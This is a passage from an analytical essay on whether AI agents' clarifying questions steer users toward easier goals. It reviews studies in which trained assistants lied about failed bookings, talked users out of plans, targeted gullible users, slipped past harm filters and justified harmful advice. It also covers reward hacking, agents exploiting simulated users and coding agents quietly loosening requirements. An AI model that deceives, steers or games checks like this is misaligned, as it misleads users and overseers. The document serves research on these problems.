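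Reduced checking could still make users less likely to challenge a steered goal. Suppose an agent asks the shop owner whether failed payments should retry automatically or only when the customer presses a button. She chooses the button, and the agent builds it. Because the agent followed her preference, she may approve the work without asking whether a customer who presses the button could pay twice. She may also be less likely to ask why payments are still failing.

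Zheng and colleagues' participants evaluated answers of about 200 words about decisions that wouldn't affect them. A shop owner might check more carefully because a mistake could cost her money, or less carefully because the software is too complex for her to inspect. The main experiment also covered only broken requirements. The researchers left out factual errors because only one of the 21 people in a pilot caught one, while six caught a broken requirement. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether clarifying questions make factual errors even harder to catch.

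### Grounding and personalisation

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in checking. The first is grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. If an assistant asks a user who will install a lock and she then sees her answer in the plan, the installation may feel settled. She then has less reason to look at it again, even though the assistant didn't ask when the lock would arrive.

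Participants' impressions of the assistant fit this account. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. They also reported having less to keep track of and less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant was not reliably different. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that people thought the particular task was better settled but did not come to see the assistant as more reliable. However, when the researchers asked directly, 81% of the people who had answered questions at least somewhat agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more.

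The second explanation is that the answer was personalised. The paragraph always matched the participant's stated preference in the parts the assistant had asked about, but followed a randomly chosen option in the other part. People may skim a paragraph that clearly fits what they have just asked for because it seems well considered. A poor fit may make them read more closely, and they could then notice a fault unrelated to their preference.

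The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of receiving a tailored paragraph, because the two always came together. Either effect would make people more accepting of the parts the assistant asked about. To separate them, researchers could ask one group questions and then give them paragraphs that ignored their replies, and give another group paragraphs that matched preferences they had entered earlier on a form, without any questions from the assistant. If checking fell in the first group, the exchange itself would be responsible, and if it fell in the second, a well-fitting answer would be enough to cause the drop.

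Zheng and colleagues think personalisation may explain much of the extra acceptance in the parts the assistant asked about, while grounding may explain why people felt less need to check the answer as a whole. They also consider the simpler possibility that people read faster because the questions had made them familiar with the topic. Familiarity could account for some of the time saved, but it doesn't by itself explain why people accepted more faults in the parts they were asked about.

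Either process could help an agent steer a user. Answering questions about a retry button may make the owner feel that the agent understands her problem. The agent then delivers the button she described, so the result also looks personalised, even though her description began with the agent's proposal.

### What satisfaction ratings can miss

The people who had answered clarifying questions rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Yet two of every three answers were faulty in both groups. Participants gave these ratings before the researchers explained the faults.

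Participants' ratings of individual answers partly reflected the faults, with faulty answers rated 0.35 points less useful than faultless ones on a seven-point scale. But answers with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about scored 0.28 points higher than those with a fault elsewhere, so ratings were a weaker indication of faults where the assistant had sought clarification.

In the e-book experiment, people who chose through a chat were more satisfied on average than those who used the search page, whether or not the model was promoting particular books. They were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. A company that measured only satisfaction would have seen an improvement over search even with the version that directed most people to sponsored books.

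Salvi and colleagues also measured how much people valued their choice by letting them exchange the book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had genuinely convinced people. But every book in a chat had come up as a good match for the person's request, and sponsorship was random, so people who chose a sponsored book may not have ended up much worse off. That explanation would be less plausible if the sponsored books had been worse, as the promoted options were in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

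After people learned which books the researchers had marked as sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had talked to a persuading model and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page. Most people still kept their book, but a rating collected before the disclosure would have missed the objections of those who changed their minds.

Similarly, a developer comparing two versions of the shop's agent couldn't tell from owners' ratings which version had given them what they wanted. Owners who answered the leading question might rate the agent as highly as those who answered the neutral one, or higher. High ratings wouldn't prove that the agent had steered anyone, because good clarifying questions also make people more satisfied. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Zheng and colleagues studied questions that didn't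 steer and the others studied advice that did.

The developer could instead ask owners whether the goal was their own, but their answers might not show whether it was, either. In the experiment with causal-inference experts, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The experts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

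## Do trained assistants learn to steer their users?

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers instructed the assistant to steer people. Training might lead an assistant to do this without instructions, but showing that directly would take a different kind of experiment. It would need an agent that chooses its own questions, and users who could settle on any of several goals, some easier to meet than others. Researchers would train the agent only on whether it delivered the agreed goal, then check whether more users settled on easy goals as training went on.

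Such an experiment would meet all four conditions for the incentive: the score depends on the agreed goal, the agent's questions affect that goal, some goals score better than others, and the agent gets credit for later results. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 meet some of these conditions, and part of one study arguably meets all four. But none trains an agent to deliver whatever goal it has agreed on with a user, so they are only indirect evidence.

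### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model held many conversations, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the assistant to write more replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth. The next round used the updated model.

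They used four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a habit such as gambling or theft, and likes replies that support this | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
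| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Lie about the booking, discourage it or stall |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one about three times the size of the Llama model.

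In the therapy and political conversations, the assistant flattered users by endorsing a desire or opinion they already held, so it didn't have to change what they wanted. The users rated a single reply, so there was no agreed goal to rate it against and no later result for training to reward. The other two kinds of conversation are closer to steering.

### Bookings the assistant can't make

In the booking conversations, a simulated user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. In the scripted opening, the assistant asks for details, the user supplies them, and the assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. The model being trained then takes over. If it admits that something went wrong, the user tends to rate it badly.

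The assistant learned three ways to avoid this during training. It told users that the booking had succeeded, which pleased them because they couldn't see that it had failed. It cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Or it carried on as if the tool had not failed and asked for more information.

The question about New York resembles steering. The user has a goal that the assistant can't meet, and the assistant suggests that she may not want it. If she drops the trip, the assistant no longer has a booking to fail at. Similarly, a coding agent that couldn't find the cause of the checkout failures might ask the shop owner, "Is it really worth chasing a fault that only happens now and then?" The requests for more information are more like the behaviour of Cursor's Composer, which asked clarifying questions to put off edits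 that might lose it points.

This set-up clearly meets two of the conditions. One goal was far easier than the other, because the booking always failed and abandoning it took no work. Training also credited each reply with later ratings, because it averaged ratings over a conversation of up to two turns and reinforced every reply in conversations that had a high average.

It is less clear whether the score depended on the goal the user settled on. She rated each reply as it came, so a question about the weather may have scored well because it didn't mention the error, even if she still wanted to go. It is also unclear how much the questions affected users' goals. Williams and colleagues had a language model judge how often the assistant discouraged a booking, which doesn't show how many users gave up their plans. The simulated error message also included an instruction not to suggest making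 the booking after an error, which could have made discouragement easier for the model to discover.

### Users who haven't made up their minds

The action-advice conversations come closest to meeting all four conditions. In one, a user stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling. After the assistant replies, another model estimates the probability that she will try it, and the simulation randomly selects whether she does with that probability. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which tends to raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

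The assistant learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. If we treat the user's decision as her goal, all four conditions hold: her later ratings depended on her decision, the assistant's reply affected that decision, one decision led to better ratings, and training credited the reply with those ratings. An agent that described only the advantages of a retry button would influence its user in the same way, by withholding relevant facts.

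This experiment differs from a clarification dialogue in two ways. The assistant gave advice instead of asking questions, and it had no task to carry out afterwards, so the favoured choice earned better ratings but was not easier to deliver. The researchers also invented the link between risky choices and good ratings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. As with the simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users, the result gives little evidence of how often such a link exists in practice.

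The conversations were also short. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attributed this to a weakness in their training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improved. This limitation matters more for clarification than for a quick request for advice, because a coding agent might ask its opening question hours before the result that determines its score.

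### Finding the users who can be influenced

In one version of the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users could give harmful replies good ratings. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and treated almost everyone else properly.

The assistant told gameable users from the others using background notes that came with each user's message. These notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A follow-up with equal numbers of both types removed any mention of gullibility and described gameable users as liking red and the others as liking blue. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful with that user.

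In another follow-up, both types of user began with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. So it often misjudged people, but it had learned to use their replies to identify whom it could influence.

A clarification dialogue gives an agent the same opportunity. If the shop owner accepts its first two suggestions without comment, the agent could learn to ask her a leading question, while asking a neutral question if an owner argues. The therapy experiments didn't involve an agreed goal or an easier task, so they only show that training can teach a model to choose its targets. But if steering worked this way, it would be hard to see in averages. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant scored no worse than the original model on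 standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by adding examples of safe behaviour to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when such examples made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's results on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them might have thought the problem was solved.

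They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions explained that hiding errors from a user was deceptive, yet it still let through many conversations in which the assistant did this. A false claim that a flight is booked contradicts the record, but an honest travel agent might also ask about the weather in New York. Penalising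 only false statements could therefore push an agent away from lying and toward steering.

The assistant's reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so we can't conclude that the assistant intended to manipulate anyone. Still, an agent that asks a leading question might also produce a considerate reason for it.

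No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, carried out at about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. This makes it less likely that the problem occurs only with simulated users, but the models in that study influenced people's judgements about whether an answer was correct, not what those people wanted.

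### Questions that please a reward model

Training can also change how an assistant asks questions when no goal is easier than another. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a counsellor, using scores from a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. The model's score kept rising during training, but its performance on a separate test of mental health conversations reached 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.37. This is a typical sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the job better.

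The researchers then repeated the training with another language model checking for such tricks. Every five steps, this model read a sample of replies, identified flaws that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote a rule against any new one. The counsellor lost points whenever it broke a rule. With these penalties, it finished at 3.80 on the separate test.

Several of the 20 rules were about questions. One penalised replies that asked two or more questions. Another penalised offering the client a menu of options, such as "either we can do this or, if you'd rather, we could do that", because it turned a therapeutic conversation into a multiple-choice exercise. Others covered questions wrapped in long hypotheticals or cautious preambles. When the counsellor was trained without penalties, more than 90% of its replies broke at least one of the 20 rules by the end of training, and the average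 number broken per reply had nearly tripled.

The instructions for the model that wrote the rules listed stacked questions among the typical tricks to look for, so the fact that it found them is weaker evidence than if it had done so unprompted. The instructions didn't mention menus of options.

In one published example, the counsellor trained without penalties gives a client a new question she hadn't asked for. The client says that she still talks to an old friend occasionally, but that the conversations aren't the same. The counsellor replies, "So the question shifts a little, doesn't it?" It says that she is no longer asking how to get those friendships back but what kind of connection suits her now, and it invites her to explore that. The shop's agent might similarly restate "I'd like payments to work" as a request for an error message. The counsellor trained with penalties asks the client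 what she misses most about the conversations. This is a single example, and Baldo and colleagues didn't measure how often the counsellor replaced a client's concern or whether the replacement was easier to address.

The same habits appeared when the researchers trained on longer exchanges, in which a simulated client answered up to four of the counsellor's replies. The score was averaged over those replies, so training could now reward a question for what followed it. The researchers again penalised stacked questions and menus of options. They had thought that a reward model might give repetitive habits lower scores once its input included the earlier conversation, but reward hacking still occurred.

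The longer version therefore meets the condition that training credits a question with later results. A menu might also affect what a client chooses to talk about, as the survey experiments suggest. But the reward model scored how replies read, not whether the counsellor had met an agreed goal, and high scores were no easier to get with one goal than with another. The counsellor therefore learned ways of questioning that could steer a client, but had no incentive to steer in any particular direction.

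Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a similar gap between score and quality when a language model did the judging. They trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation between two people, and the judge compared each attempt with what the person had actually said. The judge's scores rose steadily, while the model became worse at predicting the real lines. Human evaluators preferred the model's line to the real one in 36.5% of comparisons before training, and in none after training against the judge. The model's replies became long and overly accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details.

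That experiment meets none of the four conditions, because the model imitated a speaker and had no user or task of its own. It is still relevant to how developers build simulated users. A simulated shop owner trained this way might be far more agreeable than a real one, and an agent could then learn that users accept almost any proposal.

### Learning one simulated user's habits

Even without such training, a simulated user can be predictable enough for an agent to exploit. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer-service tasks such as arranging business travel under a company's rules. The agent talked to a simulated user and changed a database, and it scored well if the final database matched a preset target.

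To test for exploitation, the researchers trained one agent with a simulated user that replied very consistently and another with the same simulated user set to vary its wording more. They controlled this variation with the temperature, a setting that determines how randomly a language model chooses words. The agent with the consistent user earned higher scores and reached them sooner.

They then tested both agents with a different language model, GPT-4.1, playing the user. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the consistent user reached its highest score after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, though it still did well with the user it had trained on. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit its simulated user's predictable responses,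 for example with phrasing that drew out extra hints. We can't tell from the scores which phrases did this, but testing with a different user clearly exposed a weakness that wasn't visible in the training score.

This experiment meets the condition about later credit. The agents learned from the outcome of whole conversations of up to 50 turns, so training credited early questions with later results over much longer exchanges than in the booking experiments. The way the agent spoke also affected the user's replies, which shows how an agent could learn to influence them. But the score gave the agent no reason to change the user's goal, because the target database was fixed and the agent would have lost points by persuading the user to accept an easier task.

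If an agent is scored on the goal that it and the user agree on, it could learn phrases that reliably get the user to agree to an easy task, but some of these phrases might work only on the simulated user. A busy shop owner could ignore wording that GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek's model always accepted, or be swayed by wording that neither model responded to. High scores with one simulated user are therefore poor evidence of how much an agent would steer real people.

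### Settling for less without asking

An agent can also lower the standard for its work without involving the user. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases in which a coding agent considers a solution that meets a written requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that seems good enough.

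In their main example, an agent is adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The feature should let a programmer supply new values for fields that fail to convert, while preserving the fields that worked. The agent first considers applying the new values only to the failed fields, which is what the task requires. But then a failed field with no new value would lose its original error message. To keep the message, the agent decides to merge all the new data with the old, so new values can overwrite fields that were fine. It describes this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and adopts a looser reading of the requirement. The finished code fails two of 69 tests.

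To find out how common this is, the researchers paused agents on 113 long programming tasks just before they wrote any code. They sent each agent a message, presented as coming from the people in charge of the project, saying that the task description might change and asking where the agent had decided to handle a requirement differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case of satisficing in 61 tasks (54%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105 (93%). The table shows the reasons they gave.

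| Reason for departing from the requirement | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| It can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 227 |

These figures probably overstate how often agents would have delivered the wrong thing. They come from reports that the researchers prompted, and they include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two other AI systems classified the reports, and a researcher checked only the cases where the two systems disagreed. Nobody checked whether each reported choice led to code that broke the requirement. But prompting the agents to report and then reconsider these choices improved the work. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 44% to 50%.

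Specification satisficing resembles silent substitution, except that the agent has found a reading of the request that its easier or preferred solution seems to satisfy. In the cattrs example, the agent later described merging the data as the simplest implementation.

The experiment has no user whose goal could change. The tests also applied a fixed standard, so the agent gained nothing by reinterpreting a requirement. Some choices were easier to implement than others, which meets one of the four conditions. But the researchers studied finished models and didn't train them on the results, so their findings don't show whether the agents learned to do this from a score. Wang and Zhang distinguish this behavior from reward hacking because the agent can't see whether its choices will pass the tests.

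Agents could easily turn many of these private decisions into clarifying questions. The cattrs agent might have asked, "Is it all right if new data can update fields that have already converted?" A busy programmer could say yes without realising that this would overwrite good values. She would then have agreed to the weaker requirement, and a completion check based on the agreed goal would count the work as correct. Teaching agents to ask more often would turn some satisficing into helpful questions, but under that kind of check it could turn other cases into steering.

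### What users approve of in practice

*Who's in Charge?*, the study by Anthropic and University of Toronto researchers that tested a preference model, also analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

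Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. That fits the results with simulated users, where the assistant earned good ratings by supporting what they already felt like doing.

The study observed an assistant in use, so it can't show what training on those ratings would do. Two of the conditions could hold in some of these conversations, because a rating may depend partly on what the user decided during the conversation, and the assistant's replies may affect that decision. But the researchers didn't measure whether users moved toward goals that were easier for Claude to meet. Most of the harmful patterns they describe, such as confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting him, are closer to flattery than to steering.

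## When is a change of goal help, and when is it steering?

An architect who finds that a house's foundations can't carry a third storey should tell the client, even though the news will change what the client asks for. The new plan may be less work for the architect, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. Likewise, a coding agent that discovers the shop owner's request rests on a mistake should tell her, even though she may then choose a job that is easier for the agent.

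An agent that never challenged a request would avoid steering users but advise them poorly. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examines models that advise caregivers. Some models that had been recommending appropriate care switched to recommending inappropriate care when a caregiver said they preferred an inferior form of care. In conversations about elderly patients, the models asked about the patient's own preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 14.1% of their responses to such caregivers.

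People don't always want an adviser to agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people could prefer an adviser that reasoned from their values, even when it recommended an option those values didn't favour. But people were less willing to use an AI system in roles that gave it more autonomy, so a user who welcomes an agent's advice may not want the agent to act on it.

Goals also shift in ordinary software work. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from a conversation with what they then asked. Depending on the group, 53% to 69% of conversations contained at least one prompt that didn't match the stated intention. The mismatch usually began with the second prompt, just after the model's first answer. Some people may have changed their minds, while others may have described their intention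 badly at the start.

Protecting the user's original goal only makes sense if she had one. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), designers usually build systems to work out how to express the outcome a user intends, not to find out whether she has formed an intention. A person with a settled goal mainly needs the system to confirm or correct its understanding of that goal. A person with a broad aim benefits when the system breaks that aim into parts, and a person with no settled aim benefits from examples to react to.

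The shop owner may need all three kinds of help in one conversation. She is sure she wants working payments, she has only a broad idea of the fix, and she may not form a view on trading speed for reliability until the agent asks. In that case, the agent's question can influence the preference she forms, even though she had no earlier preference for it to distort.

### A model of changing preferences

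*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process, to people whose preferences can change. In the standard model, a system takes a series of actions, and one fixed reward function gives each action a number. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ.

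An action a can change both the outside situation s and the person's cognitive state. The model gives the probability of each next situation and state as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

For the shop, s includes the payment code and θ includes what the owner wants. A question can change θ without changing the code.

Any cognitive state can judge a whole course of action, including the parts that happen while the person is in a different state. The total reward according to θ is

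Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy earns the highest total according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In that case, even a complete description of what she would want in each state does not settle what the system should do.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system stops showing it, his original preferences return.

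| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| According to Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| According to his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he comes to like it. The conspiracy theorist he becomes wants the system always to show it, even when he has returned to his old views, so no policy can satisfy both.

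Suppose the designers score each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100, but every later piece scores 100. Over ten steps, showing it every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for leaving Bob alone. Influencing him scores lower over two steps (0 compared with 20) but higher over three or more.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than is possible without it, scoring by current preferences will reward the change whenever the task is long enough.

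Their variant of the cooking game Overcooked is closer to what happens in a clarification dialogue. In it, a robot and a person make soup together. The person gets extra reward for tasks she likes, and doing a task makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions is easier to please. If the person prefers plates, a robot scored on her current preferences can score higher by blocking the plates until she turns to the onions and comes to enjoy them. A leading question can likewise make the shop owner easier to satisfy by getting her to want a retry button.

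### Locking in a mistaken start

Scoring the system by the person's initial preferences means it can't gain by changing the standard it has to meet, but it can also give the system a reason to keep those preferences in place. If Bob still has his original preferences when the designers learn them, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, it keeps feeding him conspiracy content and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, since as a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more of the same.

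Lock-in can reward a system for stopping people from learning. In the soup example, a person who cares only about plates might pick up an onion because it is on her way, and then start to enjoy onions. This would lower her reward as measured by her initial preferences, so a robot scored on those preferences would try to stop her from using the onion, even if using it would help them make more soup.

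Suppose the shop owner is convinced her payment provider is at fault and asks the agent to switch to another one. An agent scored on that first request would do well if it switched providers, but badly if it showed her logs that point to a fault in her own software and she called off the switch.

The problem comes partly from treating a mistaken belief as a preference. The owner wanted working payments throughout, and she was wrong only about how to get them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of preference. One option they discuss is to score actions as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that the system gains nothing by deceiving her. But current methods for learning preferences from people's feedback mix beliefs with preferences, and separating them requires judging which beliefs are correct.

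Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences can also change people. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant scored on that ambition will push him into poetry. He then dislikes life as a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

### Eight notions of alignment

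Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count. The table applies each of them to Bob.

| Notion | Preferences that judge the system's actions | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that moment | Influences him | Rewards moving people toward preferences that score better |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Influences him | Ignores any objections he had before he changed |
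| Initial reward | Those he started with | Keeps him as he started | Locks in mistakes, and can still change people, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for anything better than the change that would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that moment, but the system must let them develop as they would have without it | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |
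| Myopic reward | Those he has at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Keeps him as it finds him | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set they choose | Requires someone to decide which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |

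ParetoUD permits a policy π only if every cognitive state rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward according to cognitive state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one whose expected reward it can't raise for one cognitive state without lowering it for another. Each piece of conspiracy content leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so ParetoUD forbids it.

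The same caution could stop an expert from correcting a client. Suppose the shop owner firmly believes that her payment plug-in will be supported for years, so she prefers a full repair to a temporary retry button. If the agent told her that the provider was about to withdraw the plug-in, she would choose the button instead. ParetoUD could forbid the agent to tell her, because she currently rates the button lower, unless the designers had separated her beliefs from her preferences.

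The researchers conclude that each of the eight notions either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

A better formula may not be enough, as another example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The rewards are identical to Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy content. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only the rewards must treat the two cases alike, so a rule that protects Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

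The shop owner's case has the same difficulty, since the leading question and the news about the plug-in can both change her goal from the repair to the retry button.

Several of the eight notions also depend on defining what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to define. It is especially hard for a clarifying agent, because even if the agent asks nothing, it must still guess what "fix our checkout failures" means.

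Kanwal and Tran propose a compromise that permits limited influence. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, then limit both the total difference over time and the change in any single step. This could detect a system that reshapes someone's tastes over months. It is less suited to distinguishing steering from advice, because accurate information about a plug-in can cause a large, sudden and welcome change, while a leading question might shift only one small decision.

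### Four features of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe influence by its incentives, intent, covertness and harm, rather than choosing whose preferences should count. The leading question at checkout rates differently on each of these four criteria.

The agent has an incentive to ask the leading question if a completion check uses the agreed goal, but not if it uses a hidden goal and gives no partial credit. The owner could hear the same question and react the same way in both cases. The incentive can therefore explain why the agent asked the question, but not whether the question was fair to her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that even a system with random settings could, in rare cases, manipulate someone.

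Intent is harder to establish. One definition requires, roughly, that a system had alternatives to the action it took and, given its own objective and model of the world, could expect no better result from any of them. To apply this, a developer would have to know whether the agent predicted that "most shops" would persuade the owner, but language models don't hold such predictions in a form that people can easily read. But if intent were left out, an agent trying random phrasings early in training would count as manipulative if it asked the leading question once by chance. Philosophers also disagree about how much intent manipulation needs. One account requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means.

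Whether the agent's influence is covert depends on what the owner needs to know. She can read every word of the question, but she doesn't know that the agent has no evidence about most shops, or that training favoured this wording because it led to easier jobs. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find it unclear which kinds of ignorance should count as covertness, but they think manipulation probably requires some. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it.

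Researchers often consider covertness together with control, which *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes as how much freedom the person keeps to decide. The leading question leaves the owner free to refuse. But *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that apparent consent isn't evidence of autonomy, because warmth, framing and the order of topics can make a decision feel like the user's own even when the agent says nothing false.

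Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By the earlier break-even calculation, the leading question harms an owner who wanted the repair and values the button at 3 out of 10, but benefits one who values it at 6, even though both heard the same unsupported claim.

These features don't always occur together. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports that in a Google DeepMind experiment with 10,101 people, a model's inclination to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. The incentive alone doesn't separate steering from help either. An agent scored on completion also has an incentive to report that the plug-in is about to disappear, because this leads the owner to the easier job.

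### Would a fully informed user endorse the change?

One criterion for a legitimate change is that the user would endorse it if she knew all the relevant facts. This works well for the two ways of arriving at a retry button. When the plug-in is about to disappear, a fully informed owner would still want the button as a stopgap. But if she learned that the button would leave payments failing and that the agent had no evidence about other shops, she would probably go back to the repair.

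The criterion resembles the old philosophical idea of an ideal observer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues quote Richard Brandt's description of such observers as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind", but doubt that anyone could put a real person in that state to ask what she wants.

Watching how the user behaves may not reveal it either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model in which a user may or may not have a fixed bias. It proves that a biased user can act exactly like an unbiased user in different circumstances, so an observer who sees only actions can do no better than guess. An observer who challenges the user can tell the two users apart if the bias depends on what the user believes, as confirmation bias does. The shop's agent might therefore have to challenge the owner's beliefs to find out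 what she would want without her biases, and those challenges could change her goal.

The criterion fails when the user's preference forms during the dialogue. Suppose one agent asks the owner to consider what each failed sale costs her, and she comes to care most about reliability. Another asks her to picture impatient customers, and she comes to care most about speed. Either way, she might end up knowing the same facts and sincerely endorsing her goal. Both conversations would meet the criterion, even if the second agent chose its questions because speed was easier to deliver.

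### Did true and relevant information cause the change?

Another criterion is what changed the user's mind. The change is legitimate if the cause was true information that mattered to her decision. This criterion allows an expert to explain why a plan won't work, and the shop's agent to report the news about the plug-in. It rules out the leading question, because the agent had no evidence for its claim that most shops use a retry button. A reviewer can often check such claims against the logs without imagining what an ideal version of the owner would want.

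The criterion fails when the agent says only true things but leaves out others that matter. Suppose the agent's 40% success rate from the earlier example is an average across two kinds of shops. Half have tidy payment code, where it succeeds at 70% of repairs, and half have tangled code, where it succeeds at 10%. After reading one shop's tidy code, the agent tells the owner, "I succeed at about 40% of these repairs, and they can take weeks." Both statements are true and relevant. But the agent doesn't tell her that her own odds are much better than average, or that customers who use the button may pay twice, and she settles for the button.

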